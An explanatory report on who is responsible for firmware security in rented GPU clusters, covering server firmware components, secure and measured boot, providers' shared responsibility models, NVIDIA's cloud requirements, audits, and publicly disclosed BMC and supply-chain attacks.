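# Hardware and firmware security in rented GPU clusters: what providers and customers are each responsible for

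## What does a customer rent, and what firmware runs beneath it?

Training a large AI model takes hundreds or thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Manufacturers commonly mount eight GPUs in one server, and a fast network joins the servers into a cluster. Many developers rent clusters rather than buy them, often from cloud companies that specialize in this. A customer who rents a whole server generally controls its operating system and everything above it. Firmware, the software stored on hardware components or loaded into them at start-up, runs beneath the operating system. The manufacturers, the provider and sometimes earlier customers have had the chance to change that firmware, and the current customer has few ways to inspect it.

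### The providers and their customers

The industry calls these companies neoclouds. They are providers outside the largest general-purpose clouds (Amazon, Microsoft, Google), and their main business is renting out GPUs. Leading neoclouds include CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda, Crusoe and Nscale. Many started in cryptocurrency mining, which also needs GPUs in bulk. CoreWeave, for example, began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, according to Verdict. Estimates of how many neoclouds exist depend on which companies are counted. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* puts the number above 100, with ten to 15 operating at meaningful scale in the United States. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a rating of GPU clouds for the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked 209 providers, including the largest clouds.

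Neoclouds are small only in comparison with the largest cloud providers. CoreWeave (2026), the biggest neocloud, reported revenue of $3.66 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power. Nebius had revenue of $981 million in its latest quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS*. The cloud infrastructure market totaled $167.7 billion in the third quarter, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), with Amazon holding 26% and CoreWeave roughly 2%. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts combined neocloud revenue at more than $25 billion for 2025, including $9 billion in the last quarter. Four quarters at that rate would total $36 billion for 2026, and revenue was then growing at over 200% a year. These totals are uncertain because an earlier Synergy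 release, *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year*, counted OpenAI as a neocloud and included its chatbot subscriptions.

The customers range from start-ups and research labs to the largest AI companies. Small customers come for the price, since neoclouds charge as much as 85% less for a GPU than the largest clouds, according to McKinsey. Large ones come for capacity. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft as neocloud customers, and *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026. Some providers depend heavily on one such customer. Microsoft supplied 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to Verdict. A customer of that size can negotiate how the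 provider runs its machines, while a start-up with a few dozen servers will mostly get the standard terms.

### Three forms of rental

In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets a whole physical server, with no virtualisation layer between its operating system and the hardware. The customer normally has root, the Linux administrator account, and can replace the kernel, install drivers and send commands directly to the network cards and drives. McKinsey describes bare metal as the dominant model among neoclouds. Nanos and colleagues report that the leading AI developers also favour bare-metal clusters and generally leave the operator with read-only access. This keeps the provider's staff from changing the customer's software, but it does not determine who holds the password to the management computer on the server board, which can cut the power or rewrite firmware regardless of what the operating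 system permits.

A virtual machine is a software-defined computer. The provider runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical server among several virtual machines or gives nearly all of it to one, and the customer has root access only inside its own virtual machine. For GPU work, the hypervisor usually passes the physical GPUs through so that the customer's driver controls them directly, but the customer cannot access the motherboard's firmware or the management computer. The hypervisor normally emulates the virtual machine's start-up firmware and security chip in software.

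The third form is a managed cluster, where the provider also installs and runs the software that spreads work across the servers. This is usually Kubernetes, which schedules containers (packaged programs that share a machine's operating system), or Slurm, a job queue from supercomputing. The customer submits training jobs and may manage the cluster's users and settings without being an administrator on any single server. Providers differ in how much administrator access they give. In their 2025 rating criteria, Nanos and colleagues listed sudo, the Linux command for acting as administrator, among the reasonable defaults on a cluster. They also asked that customers be able to profile GPU programs without it, which implies that some providers withhold it. Some of the providers they tested had never installed Slurm until about a week before handing over a cluster.

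A customer may have a physical server to itself and still not control it, because managed software can run directly on the hardware. CoreWeave runs Kubernetes this way, without a hypervisor. Each server contains a DPU (data processing unit), a network card with its own processor and Linux system. The DPU keeps customers' networks separate and handles network boot, in which the server loads its operating system over the network, through the DPU, instead of from its own drive.

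### The parts that run firmware

NVIDIA's DGX H100 is a useful example because NVIDIA publishes a list of its firmware with every update. The server holds eight GPUs on one tray and the main processors, drives and management electronics on another. The *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists parts from eight other suppliers: Delta and LiteOn for power supplies, Broadcom and Astera Labs for the chips that route data inside the server, Intel for network adapters, and Samsung, Micron and Kioxia for drives. An older edition, the *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1*, also lists the ConnectX-7 network cards and a BlueField-3 DPU. The newer DGX B300 has much the same layout, with ConnectX-8 cards on the GPU tray, according to the *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*.

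UEFI, the successor to BIOS, is the motherboard firmware that initialises the processors and memory and then starts the operating system. The BMC (baseboard management controller) is a small separate computer on the server board with its own network connection. Through it, the provider can turn the machine on or off, monitor it and update it, even when no operating system is running. The storage locations in the table generally apply to servers of this type, though details differ between models.

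| Part | Where its firmware sits | Who can normally change it | After an operating-system reinstall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motherboard (UEFI/BIOS) | Flash chip on the motherboard | Whoever controls the BMC; often root on the server, with the server maker's tool | Stays |
| BMC | Its own flash memory | Holders of the BMC administrator password; on many models, root on the server | Stays, along with BMC accounts and settings |
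| GPU | Flash memory on each GPU module | Whoever controls the BMC; root on the server, with NVIDIA's tools | Stays, except for a portion that the driver loads afresh from disk |
| GPU switch (NVSwitch), which links the eight GPUs | Flash memory on the GPU board | Whoever controls the BMC, with the update package for the GPU tray | Stays |
| Network card (ConnectX) | Flash chip on the card | Root on the server | Stays |
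| DPU (BlueField) | Flash memory and a small drive on the card | The provider, through the card's own management port; root on the server if the provider leaves that route open | Stays, including the DPU's own operating system |
| Drives | Reserved memory inside each drive | Root on the server, with standard drive commands | Stays |

The last column follows from what an installer overwrites, which is the part of a drive that holds ordinary files. Almost none of this firmware is stored there. The exception on the GPU is a file that comes with NVIDIA's driver, which the driver loads into one of the GPU's internal processors each time it starts. A clean install of a genuine driver therefore replaces that file.

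The DPU has more firmware and software components than any other single card. NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features*, the release notes for its management software, refer to a BMC on the card, UEFI firmware, network firmware and an operating system, so the DPU is practically a second server inside the first. How much of it the host can reach depends on the operating mode the provider selects.

An administrator can change firmware either "out of band", through the BMC's network port and a standard web interface named Redfish, or from the server's own operating system. For a DGX H100, NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* lists the BMC's address, a user name and a password as prerequisites, and the provider would ordinarily keep those. But someone with root access can still do a lot from the server itself. The same page gives a command that an administrator types on the server to reset the BMC, and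 Lenovo tells administrators of its rack-scale GB300 system to update the ConnectX-8 cards from the operating system with NVIDIA's card tools. A bare-metal customer can therefore often replace the firmware on a network card or drive without access to the BMC. Replacing firmware is also easier than inspecting it, because the version number that a card reports comes from the firmware being inspected.

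New firmware for the DGX H100's root-of-trust chips and programmable logic chips takes effect only after someone cuts power to every power supply, either by unplugging them or by using a remotely controlled power strip. According to NVIDIA, updating the processor tray from version 26.03.2 to 26.07.2 takes about 85 minutes when parts are updated one at a time, and the GPU tray takes another 11 minutes. The provider has to take the server out of the customer's training job at least for the restart.

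### What happens when the server starts

When a provider switches on a DGX H100 for a new customer, the first component to check firmware is the root of trust. Everyone assumes this hardware behaves correctly, because nothing earlier exists to test it. The DGX has separate root-of-trust chips for the BMC and for the UEFI firmware; NVIDIA lists these chips as "ERoT", for external root of trust. Each chip verifies the manufacturer's digital signature on the firmware in flash memory, and only then lets the BMC or the main processor run it. The chips have updatable firmware too, so the assumption of correct behaviour ultimately rests on a small piece of unchangeable code and a key inside the chip.

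Secure boot extends signature checking to the operating system. The UEFI firmware verifies the boot loader, the short program that starts the operating system, and the boot loader verifies the operating system's kernel. If a signature fails, the server stops booting. A hierarchy of keys determines which signatures are accepted. The platform key at the top is used to approve key-exchange keys, whose holders can change the list of accepted signers. The July 2026 update for the DGX H100 added a Microsoft key-exchange key signed with NVIDIA's platform key, so both companies can influence which software may start on that server. Secure boot will still accept an old boot loader with a known flaw if its signature is valid and nobody has revoked it. A person with access to the UEFI settings can also usually turn secure boot off.

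Measured boot stops nothing and records everything. Before each component runs, the one before it computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the component changes. The server folds each fingerprint into a running value:

new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next component)

If the UEFI firmware has fingerprint *u* and the boot loader *b*, and the value starts at zero, the result is hash(hash(0, *u*), *b*). Altering, omitting or reordering a component gives a different result, and software that runs later cannot restore the expected one. The first measurement has to come from a root of trust, because malicious code that takes it can record the genuine firmware's fingerprint in place of its own.

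The running values sit in the TPM (trusted platform module), a security chip or function with a few protected registers and a private key that never leaves it. Software can add to the start-up registers but cannot set them to a chosen value, and they return to their starting state only on a restart. The TPM stores what the start-up code sends and signs statements about it, but does not inspect the server itself. NVIDIA's list includes a separate firmware version for the DGX H100's TPM.

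Attestation lets someone else check the stored record. The new customer sends the server a random number, the TPM signs that number together with its registers, and the customer verifies the signature. The random number prevents the replay of an old response. The customer then compares the register values with reference values, which are the measurements that genuine components should produce. The TPM's record mostly covers what the main processor ran at start-up. GPUs, network cards, DPUs and drives run their own firmware on their own processors, so each device has to supply its own evidence through a separate protocol.

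### The companies behind one server

NVIDIA also sells its GPU boards to other manufacturers, and most rented servers carry another company's name. The server maker adds the motherboard, the BMC and the UEFI firmware. One Cisco server, for example, runs Cisco firmware on its BMC, NVIDIA firmware on its network cards and Micron firmware on its drives. The server maker may not have written all the firmware it adds. *The Neocloud Hardware Management Stack* (2025), an overview on an unofficial website and so only a rough guide, reports that the big Taiwanese manufacturers nearly all use a BMC chip from ASPEED with firmware from another supplier, AMI.

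A firmware fix for the GPU board in a Dell server involves three companies. NVIDIA writes and signs the new firmware. Dell appears to repackage it for delivery through iDRAC, its version of the BMC, judging from its *PowerEdge* support note. The provider decides when to install it and moves the customer's work elsewhere. The provider's published responsibility model may make it responsible for the fix, but it cannot write the firmware and may have to wait for both suppliers.

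Another company often owns the building. At Vineland, New Jersey, Nebius relies on an outside site operator, DataOne. Asianet Newsable reports that capacity there fell behind schedule after DataOne wound down temporary power. Such a landlord has no legitimate reason to log in to the servers, but its staff may control the doors and the power, and may sometimes replace failed parts.

A customer may also rent from a reseller rather than from the company that owns the machine. In its first rating of GPU clouds, SemiAnalysis marked down some providers for offering machines that belonged to other GPU companies without a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's assessment of a firm's security controls, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*. The reseller may have no access to the BMC, and it has to pass the customer's questions about firmware to the owner,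 with whom the customer has no agreement.

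## Who is responsible for the hardware and firmware on paper?

Cloud companies publish shared responsibility models, which list the security tasks they take on and those they leave to the customer. The lists are usually clear about buildings, power, operating systems and data, but they seldom mention firmware. Of the six documents compared here, only DigitalOcean's and Google's mention it in their text. DigitalOcean forbids customers to change it, and Google's entry concerns a machine on the customer's own premises.

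### What the published models cover

The documents differ in scope. CoreWeave describes its managed Kubernetes service in a table of 16 layers. Verda's and Hot Aisle's documents, both titled *Shared Responsibility Model*, cover all the services these two smaller providers sell. DigitalOcean's *Bare Metal GPU Agreements* is a set of contract terms from a general-purpose cloud far smaller than Amazon or Google. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* is part of a reference architecture, a design NVIDIA offers to companies building clouds for many customers. Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility model* applies to an appliance cut off from outside networks, so it is only a rough comparison for a rented GPU server.

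| Company | Closest wording to firmware | Is firmware mentioned? | Who updates it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | "Server hardware, GPUs, NICs" (network cards) | No | CoreWeave, by implication |
| Verda | "Hardware" and "physical infrastructure" | Not in the text | Verda, by implication |
| Hot Aisle | "Compute power" and "hardware drivers" | No | Hot Aisle, by implication |
| DigitalOcean | "The security of the infrastructure" | Yes, in a list of changes customers may not make | DigitalOcean, by implication |
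| NVIDIA reference architecture | Everything from the host operating system down to physical security | Not in the text | The provider, by implication |
| Google Cloud appliance | "Firmware + OS" | Yes | Google supplies updates and the customer installs them |

A customer could reasonably take "server hardware" to include the firmware stored on it. Even then, the customer has no deadline for a fix, no agreed firmware version and no right to see evidence. CoreWeave's more formal document, *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?*, is even vaguer, and its nearest term is "compute." CoreWeave's security page divides compute into the operating system, container support, hardware drivers, health checks and endpoint detection (software that watches a machine for signs of an intruder).

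CoreWeave probably does more work on firmware than it promises. A copy of one of its job adverts survives on a recruitment site, and it sought someone to design safe firmware rollouts, investigate firmware vulnerabilities and feed firmware data into the company's monitoring. But the advert only describes work that CoreWeave wants done, and customers cannot hold the company to it.

Hot Aisle's model, last modified in May 2024, repeats whole sentences from CoreWeave's with the company name changed, so the two don't offer independent views of how to divide the work. Some of its entries are also wrong. For example, the description beside "perimeter monitoring" is about the integrity of hardware drivers. A customer in a dispute with Hot Aisle would have trouble establishing what the company had agreed to do.

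None of the six companies assigns component manufacturers a separate role. NVIDIA divides responsibility among the operator, tenant and end user, although NVIDIA itself writes and signs much of the servers' firmware.

### How the form of rental changes the answer

Responsibility for firmware is clearest with virtual machines. The customer maintains the guest operating system, and the provider maintains the hypervisor and everything beneath it. Only the provider can maintain the motherboard's firmware and the BMC, because the customer cannot access them. The same division applies to some customers who rent all the GPUs in a server. Nanos and colleagues note that Nebius and Crusoe use virtual machines, even though they do not split servers between customers, because virtual machines make storage and network isolation easier to manage.

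In a managed cluster, the provider is also responsible for the operating system and the drivers. CoreWeave manages both but lets the customer choose which driver version each group of servers runs. Because part of the GPU's firmware comes with the driver, the customer is also choosing that firmware, probably without realizing it. CoreWeave moves customers to a newer version only when the old one is no longer supported. Until then, a customer who stays on an old driver also keeps the old firmware that came with it, even though CoreWeave counts firmware as its own responsibility.

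Responsibility is least settled for bare metal. *Navigating Neocloud*, a brief from Cisco, which sells security products to this market, makes the bare-metal customer responsible for the operating system and GPU drivers, and the provider responsible for the building, the network and the health of the physical GPUs. The brief warns that outdated GPU firmware can give an attacker a lasting foothold, but its division of responsibilities assigns the firmware to neither side. It does list firmware patching among what a provider must do to earn a top ClusterMAX rating.

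CoreWeave's general rule is that customers are responsible for whatever is within their "absolute control". A bare-metal customer with root access can often rewrite a network card's firmware, but so can the provider, so neither has absolute control of it. The rule therefore makes CoreWeave responsible for firmware that its customers may be able to alter.

DigitalOcean deals with this problem by contract. Its bare-metal customers need written approval to make changes through the BMC, update the "firmware interface" (presumably UEFI), load modified firmware onto GPUs or alter drive settings. The list doesn't mention network cards, though DigitalOcean describes it as non-exhaustive. Customers who need a different BIOS setting have to open a support ticket, and some changes require the company to set the server up again, according to DigitalOcean's *Native Cloud*. These terms give DigitalOcean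 grounds for a claim against a customer who breaks them, but they don't stop anyone with root from running a firmware tool or assure a new customer that the previous one complied.

### NVIDIA's requirements for AI clouds

*NVIDIA Requirements for AI Clouds* (NVIDIA, 2026) assigns firmware tasks in much more detail than any of the responsibility models. It sets out what companies must deliver when they rent GPU capacity to NVIDIA for its DGX Cloud service. The current version, 2.4, dated 1 September 2026, added requirements on daily operations.

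The document binds NVIDIA Cloud Partners, the providers in NVIDIA's partner programme, when they supply capacity to NVIDIA. Other companies can use it as a reference. In a companion guide, NVIDIA describes it more broadly as the general standard for any partner delivering GPU capacity, and it expects partners to offer the same services to all their customers. Customers other than NVIDIA can enforce this only if they write the requirements into their own contracts. NVIDIA's test suite, AI Cloud Ready, doesn't cover every requirement. Where no clear test exists, providers grade themselves and a review follows.

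Requirement SEC12 obliges the provider to place the BMC on a dedicated, restricted network, block access from the internet and from ordinary corporate networks, and admit staff only through a hardened gateway server. Other requirements oblige the provider to keep the BMC off every network that customers can reach and to disable IPMI, an older protocol for managing servers. The separation may be logical rather than physical, so it can depend on the configuration of a switch. Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026 and found that some providers had left BMC networks open, which was one of the ways the testers could see information about other customers.

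SEC12 applies only to the network, so it does not stop root from changing the BMC from inside the server on models that allow it. Disabling IPMI might partly prevent this, but NVIDIA does not specify whether its IPMI rule covers the channel inside the server.

Under SEC22, every platform must support a hardware root of trust, specified by NVIDIA as TPM 2.0, and the provider must turn on UEFI secure boot. CNP09 extends well beyond the main processor's start-up and requires all firmware to be cryptographically signed and attested during boot. The provider must also return the firmware to a known good state between customers. SEC21 adds a requirement to wipe drives and memory. NVIDIA leaves out some details that a customer would need, such as who receives the attestation, which reference values apply, and whether "all firmware" includes the firmware in drives and power supplies.

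NVIDIA says a provider "should" have a robust process for updating firmware, which is weaker than the "must" and "shall" it reserves for obligations. The provider must still fix known vulnerabilities in its infrastructure, but each service agreement sets its own deadlines. The provider must also release firmware changes in stages and should let the customer try new firmware on a development cluster first.

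A customer can also delay a fix. For planned maintenance, NVIDIA expects the customer to have at least two weeks to hand back a server, and the customer accepts the risk of using it in the meantime. This is a rare case where a document explicitly gives the customer part of the risk from an unpatched machine. In an emergency, the provider can cut the two weeks to minutes.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits test

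In requirement SEC19, NVIDIA requires a SOC 2 report, Type 1 or better, that covers security, availability and confidentiality across all services and data centre infrastructure. In a SOC 2 report, the provider describes its system and controls, and an independent accountant gives an opinion on them using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For Type 1, the accountant judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. For Type 2, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. A provider can therefore meet NVIDIA's minimum without any auditor checking that its staff followed the procedures over time.

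The criteria cover broad areas such as access, system changes and vulnerability detection, and each company writes its own controls to meet them. If a provider's control requires staff to install critical BMC updates within 30 days, a Type 2 auditor would pick a sample of updates and compare the dates on the tickets. If no control mentions firmware, the auditor may have nothing about firmware to test. In either case, the auditor would not ordinarily read the firmware from a server and compare it with the manufacturer's reference values.

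ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security across an organisation. The company assesses its risks, selects controls, and records why it included or left out each control in the standard's annex. Several of those controls could extend to firmware, including the ones on technical vulnerabilities, configuration and the reuse of equipment. An auditor certifies that the management process is in order within a stated scope, but does not certify individual machines.

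CoreWeave's *The Bar CISOs Should Set for AI Infrastructure* reports that SOC 2 Type II covers the company's bare-metal services as well as its Kubernetes services. It also reports "alignment" with ISO 27001 and two related cloud standards, which is a weaker claim than certification because a company can make it without an outside auditor. CoreWeave requires the colocation companies that house its servers to follow SOC 2 and ISO 27001 too.

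Providers commonly share the full SOC 2 report under a confidentiality agreement, and a customer concerned about firmware can learn more from it than from the badge on a website. The system description shows whether firmware is in scope. The report also identifies suppliers whose controls the auditor left out, which may include the owner of the building. Under "complementary user entity controls", it lists the tasks that the provider assumes its customers perform. If a provider expects bare-metal customers to maintain the firmware on their network cards, that task should be listed there.

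### Which tasks nobody has been given

The table shows the role of each of the three parties in the main firmware tasks. The NVIDIA requirements it cites bind providers only for capacity they supply to NVIDIA. None of the documents sets out duties for the manufacturer, so its entries are based on how firmware reaches a server.

| Task | Provider | Customer | Manufacturer | Assigned on paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
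| Choose the firmware version | Usually decides in practice | Should be able to test new firmware first (NVIDIA) | Releases versions | **No** |
| Patch it | Must fix known vulnerabilities (NVIDIA) | Hands back the server for maintenance (NVIDIA) | Writes and signs the fix | Yes, to the provider |
| Verify that it is genuine | Must have firmware attested during boot (NVIDIA) | No stated role | Normally publishes reference values | **In part: nobody has the task of checking the result** |
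| Isolate the BMC | Must do so (NVIDIA) | Must not make changes through the BMC (DigitalOcean) | No stated role | Yes, to the provider |
| Reset it between customers | Must do so (NVIDIA) | No stated role | No stated role | Yes, to the provider |
| Monitor hardware health | Does so (CoreWeave, Hot Aisle, NVIDIA) | No stated role | No stated role | Yes, to the provider |
| Monitor firmware for tampering | Must detect unapproved configuration changes, which may include firmware (NVIDIA) | No stated role | No stated role | **Not explicitly** |
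| Supply evidence to the customer | Must let the customer read firmware versions (NVIDIA) | No stated role | No stated role | **Only for version numbers** |

A provider could carry out every task assigned to it here and still leave the customer unable to tell whether the firmware is genuine. NVIDIA requires an interface through which customers can read the firmware versions of servers and switch trays, which helps them find machines that have missed an update. But the firmware itself reports these versions, so an attacker who has altered it could falsify them. NVIDIA treats software that actively looks for intruders on the provider's own hosts and management systems as optional.

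Patching also depends on when the provider learns of a flaw. NVIDIA runs an embargo programme that gives enrolled companies advance notice of vulnerabilities, and Nanos and colleagues advise neoclouds to join it so they can prepare patches before publication. A provider outside the programme finds out on the same day as potential attackers. None of the responsibility models requires a provider to enrol.

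### What large AI developers negotiate

The biggest customers ask for more than the standard terms. Nanos and colleagues report that security chiefs at newer AI labs now take part in contract negotiations, and that the leading developers insist on "zero-trust" policies in addition to whole bare-metal clusters and read-only access for the operator. Under zero trust, every request from a person or machine must be authenticated and authorized, even if it comes from inside the network. The contracts are mostly private, so it is hard to know how many mention firmware.

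NVIDIA's requirements are a public example of what a large customer can demand. The provider's staff must use multifactor authentication and hold only the permissions their duties require. The provider must log every administrative action that affects production systems and who took it. High-risk actions require two authorised people, and the provider must enforce this technically, with a time-limited exception for emergencies. NVIDIA does not list which actions are high-risk, so the two-person rule could stop a single employee from rewriting firmware through the BMC only if the provider classes firmware updates as high-risk.

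NVIDIA also requires providers to get approval from one of its own risk officers before making an exception and leaving a vulnerability unpatched. Customers without NVIDIA's leverage can still use the document as a list of questions for their provider.

Limits on operator access have a drawback for the server's next customer, because the provider may lose records that could show somebody ran a firmware tool on the server. Standard terms often let the provider monitor the customer's operating system. DigitalOcean forbids its bare-metal customers to disable audit logging or block the export of logs to its collectors. CoreWeave includes CrowdStrike, a commercial endpoint detection product, in its Kubernetes clusters by default.

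A developer that keeps the operator out may remove that source of evidence. NVIDIA wants providers to monitor the hardware without placing software inside the customer's workloads. This better protects the current customer's privacy, but the provider learns less about what that customer did to the firmware.

### Lava's scan of exposed monitoring services

Security scans in 2026 showed how easily it can become unclear who is responsible for even ordinary software on a rented server. DCGM Exporter is an NVIDIA tool that reads temperature, memory use, errors and other data from a server's GPUs and publishes it over the network for a monitoring system to collect. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports that the security company Lava scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000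 servers that exposed the tool publicly without requiring a password. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and exposed data from over 12,000 different GPUs. These ranged from B300s, built for large AI workloads, to consumer gaming cards, so many of the servers were probably not part of training clusters.

About a quarter of the servers also exposed a debugging feature that let an outsider exhaust the tool's memory and crash it, possibly slowing the training job on the same machine. Lava's researchers first assumed that the operators had misconfigured the servers, but then reproduced the behaviour with NVIDIA's official software package, unmodified. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 for severity and published a security bulletin in July. The debugging feature is off by default in current versions.

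The largest group of exposed machines was at Voltage Park, a GPU cloud provider. Lava found 71 public DCGM exporters there and 672 public copies of Node Exporter, a similar tool for the rest of the server. Voltage Park confirmed that customers had deployed all of the DCGM exporters and most of the Node Exporters, and its security team contacted the affected customers. By that account, NVIDIA shipped the unsafe default, customers installed the tool where the internet could reach it, and the provider's network let the traffic through.

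Lava's scan found 12,096 public Node Exporters that reported on NVIDIA network adapters, including their firmware versions. Some also gave BIOS details. An attacker who knows the exact version can look up its known vulnerabilities, though the scan found no compromised firmware. In Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, Lava's technology chief said that providers are adding capacity faster than they can secure it, and that customers often do not know what they have inherited or exposed.

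The published responsibility models would not have made clear who should have closed the port. CoreWeave holds customers responsible for components they install, which would make the customer responsible for the exporter. But it also lists "Network Policies and Firewalls" among the customer's tasks and "Firewalling" among its own, and Hot Aisle divides the work the same way. NVIDIA's requirements are clearer. The provider must block public internet access by default, so a customer would have to deliberately open the connection to expose a monitoring tool.

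## How can the hardware or firmware under a training job be compromised?

An attacker can reach the firmware under a training job over the provider's management network, through a supplier or shipper before delivery, as a member of the provider's staff, or as another customer on the same hardware. Most public evidence of real attacks involves baseboard management controllers (BMCs). Some cases of tampering before delivery are documented, while others are disputed. Staff tampering rarely becomes public, and so far only researchers have demonstrated attacks between customers sharing a GPU.

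### What an attacker gains

The most valuable thing on a training cluster is usually the model. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are held in GPU memory during the run, and the job regularly saves copies called checkpoints to storage. An attacker who steals a late checkpoint gets most of what the customer paid for. The training data may be confidential too. The servers also hold credentials, such as access keys for the customer's storage and code, which an attacker could use to get into the customer's own systems.

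Other attackers may want to change the model without the customer noticing, by altering the weights, the data or the software that does the calculations. Disrupting the job is easier because a large job usually spreads every step over all its servers, so one failure can stop the run until the customer restarts it from the last checkpoint.

What an attacker can do depends on which component they compromise. If it is a device such as a GPU or network card, a common limit is the IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the server's main memory the device can access.

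| Component the attacker controls | What it gives access to | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Power, start-up settings and much of the server's other firmware | Reaching the operating system usually requires a restart, which interrupts the job |
| Motherboard firmware (UEFI) | The operating system as it starts, and then the data and credentials it handles | Signature checks at start-up |
| GPU firmware | Weights, data and results in GPU memory | The manufacturer's signature on the firmware |
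| Network card or DPU | Data and checkpoints in transit; sometimes main memory | Encrypted traffic; the IOMMU |
| Drive | Data and checkpoints stored on it | Encryption before the server writes the data |
| Power supply | Lost time only | Spare power supplies |

The baseboard management controller (BMC) ordinarily has no direct access to GPU memory, so an attacker who controls it and wants to steal weights would probably have to restart the server with altered software and wait for the customer to load the job again. Stopping the job is easier, because the attacker can use the BMC to cut the power.

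### Attacks through the management network

In March 2025 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* explains that a remote attacker could gain full administrator access without a password by making a request look as if it came from the server itself. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium lists AMD, ARM, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the manufacturers whose servers use the firmware.

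The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025, citing "evidence of active exploitation". It was the first BMC flaw on the list. Federal civilian agencies had until 16 July to act, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the official US record of the flaw. CISA only urged other organisations to patch, so the deadline did not bind private GPU clouds. CISA named no attacker or victim, so its entry does not show whether anyone used the flaw against a GPU cluster.

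Eclypsium says an attacker who controls a BMC could alter firmware, run ransomware beneath the operating system, and send voltage commands that permanently destroy hardware. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, does not report that anyone has used this flaw to do these things.

A provider can remove much of the risk by keeping its BMCs on a closed network. Not every operator does, and Censys' *July 2 Advisory* shows a MegaRAC login page that was open to the internet. Even a closed network may not be enough, because the flaw is in the Redfish Host Interface, which links a server's operating system to its BMC. An attacker who already has root on the server may be able to exploit the flaw from there.

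Patching the BMC fixes the vulnerability, but it may not remove an attacker who has already changed the firmware. In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described the best-known real example, an implant called iLOBleed that it had found in iLO, the BMC on HP servers. Attackers had used it to wipe the servers' drives repeatedly. The implant also blocked firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded, so an administrator who tried to remove it by updating the BMC would have seen the new version number even though the implant was still there. Amnpardaz could not establish how the attackers had got in.

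The affected HP servers predate today's GPU machines, and later models check the iLO firmware against a hardware root of trust. Such checks can also fail. In September 2025 Binarly, another firmware security company, published two flaws that let a modified firmware image pass verification on Supermicro's BMCs. One bypassed Supermicro's fix for an earlier flaw that NVIDIA's security researchers had found. Binarly reported that the other also bypassed the BMC's root of trust.

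An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC to use either Supermicro flaw. An attacker who has stolen a password can use the flaws to keep access even after the password is changed. Binarly demonstrated the flaws in research, and Supermicro said at the time that it knew of no real attacks.

### Tampering before delivery

A supplier is hard to guard against because it may hold the key that signs the firmware. If someone there adds malicious code before signing, every later signature check will accept it. A shipper normally has no signing key, so it would have to alter the hardware or exploit a flaw in the checks.

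In the best-documented example of tampering in transit, staff at the US National Security Agency intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed implants and sent the packages on to their buyers. The practice is described in a 2010 agency document that the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. The document did not concern GPU servers, but a provider's servers pass through similar delivery chains.

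The most famous claim of tampering with server hardware remains unproven. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro motherboards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The report relied mainly on unnamed officials and company insiders.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials of Bloomberg's report of malicious chips on Supermicro boards. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and an outside firm that Supermicro hired to examine its boards found no malicious chips. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer article in 2021, this time with some named sources. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board, the evidence that could settle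 the matter.

In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small device that could alter a Supermicro BMC's firmware as the BMC read it from flash memory. His demonstration countered the objection that such a chip could not work, but it is not evidence of whether anyone had installed one.

### Tampering by the provider's staff

An employee may be able to compromise a server without exploiting a software flaw. Someone with the BMC password can boot the server from different software, or install an old firmware version that has a valid signature and a known weakness, unless the hardware blocks older versions. A technician in the building can swap a drive or network card, or connect equipment to the motherboard. The landlord's staff and outside repair engineers may be able to do the same. Physical access also allows attacks on confidential computing, the hardware protection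 designed to keep the operator out of a customer's work.

There is no well-known public case of a GPU provider's employee altering firmware to attack a customer. That is weak evidence about how often it happens, since the provider might not notice an attack and would have little reason to publicise one. It is more practical for a customer to ask how many people could alter the firmware without anyone else's help or approval.

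### Attacks from another customer on the same GPU

A provider can rent one GPU to several customers by running their programs in turn or side by side. Companies that train large models usually avoid sharing GPUs this way by renting whole servers. But a previous customer of the same server can still leave altered firmware behind, as Eclypsium demonstrated in its 2019 Cloudborne research (recounted in its *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI*).

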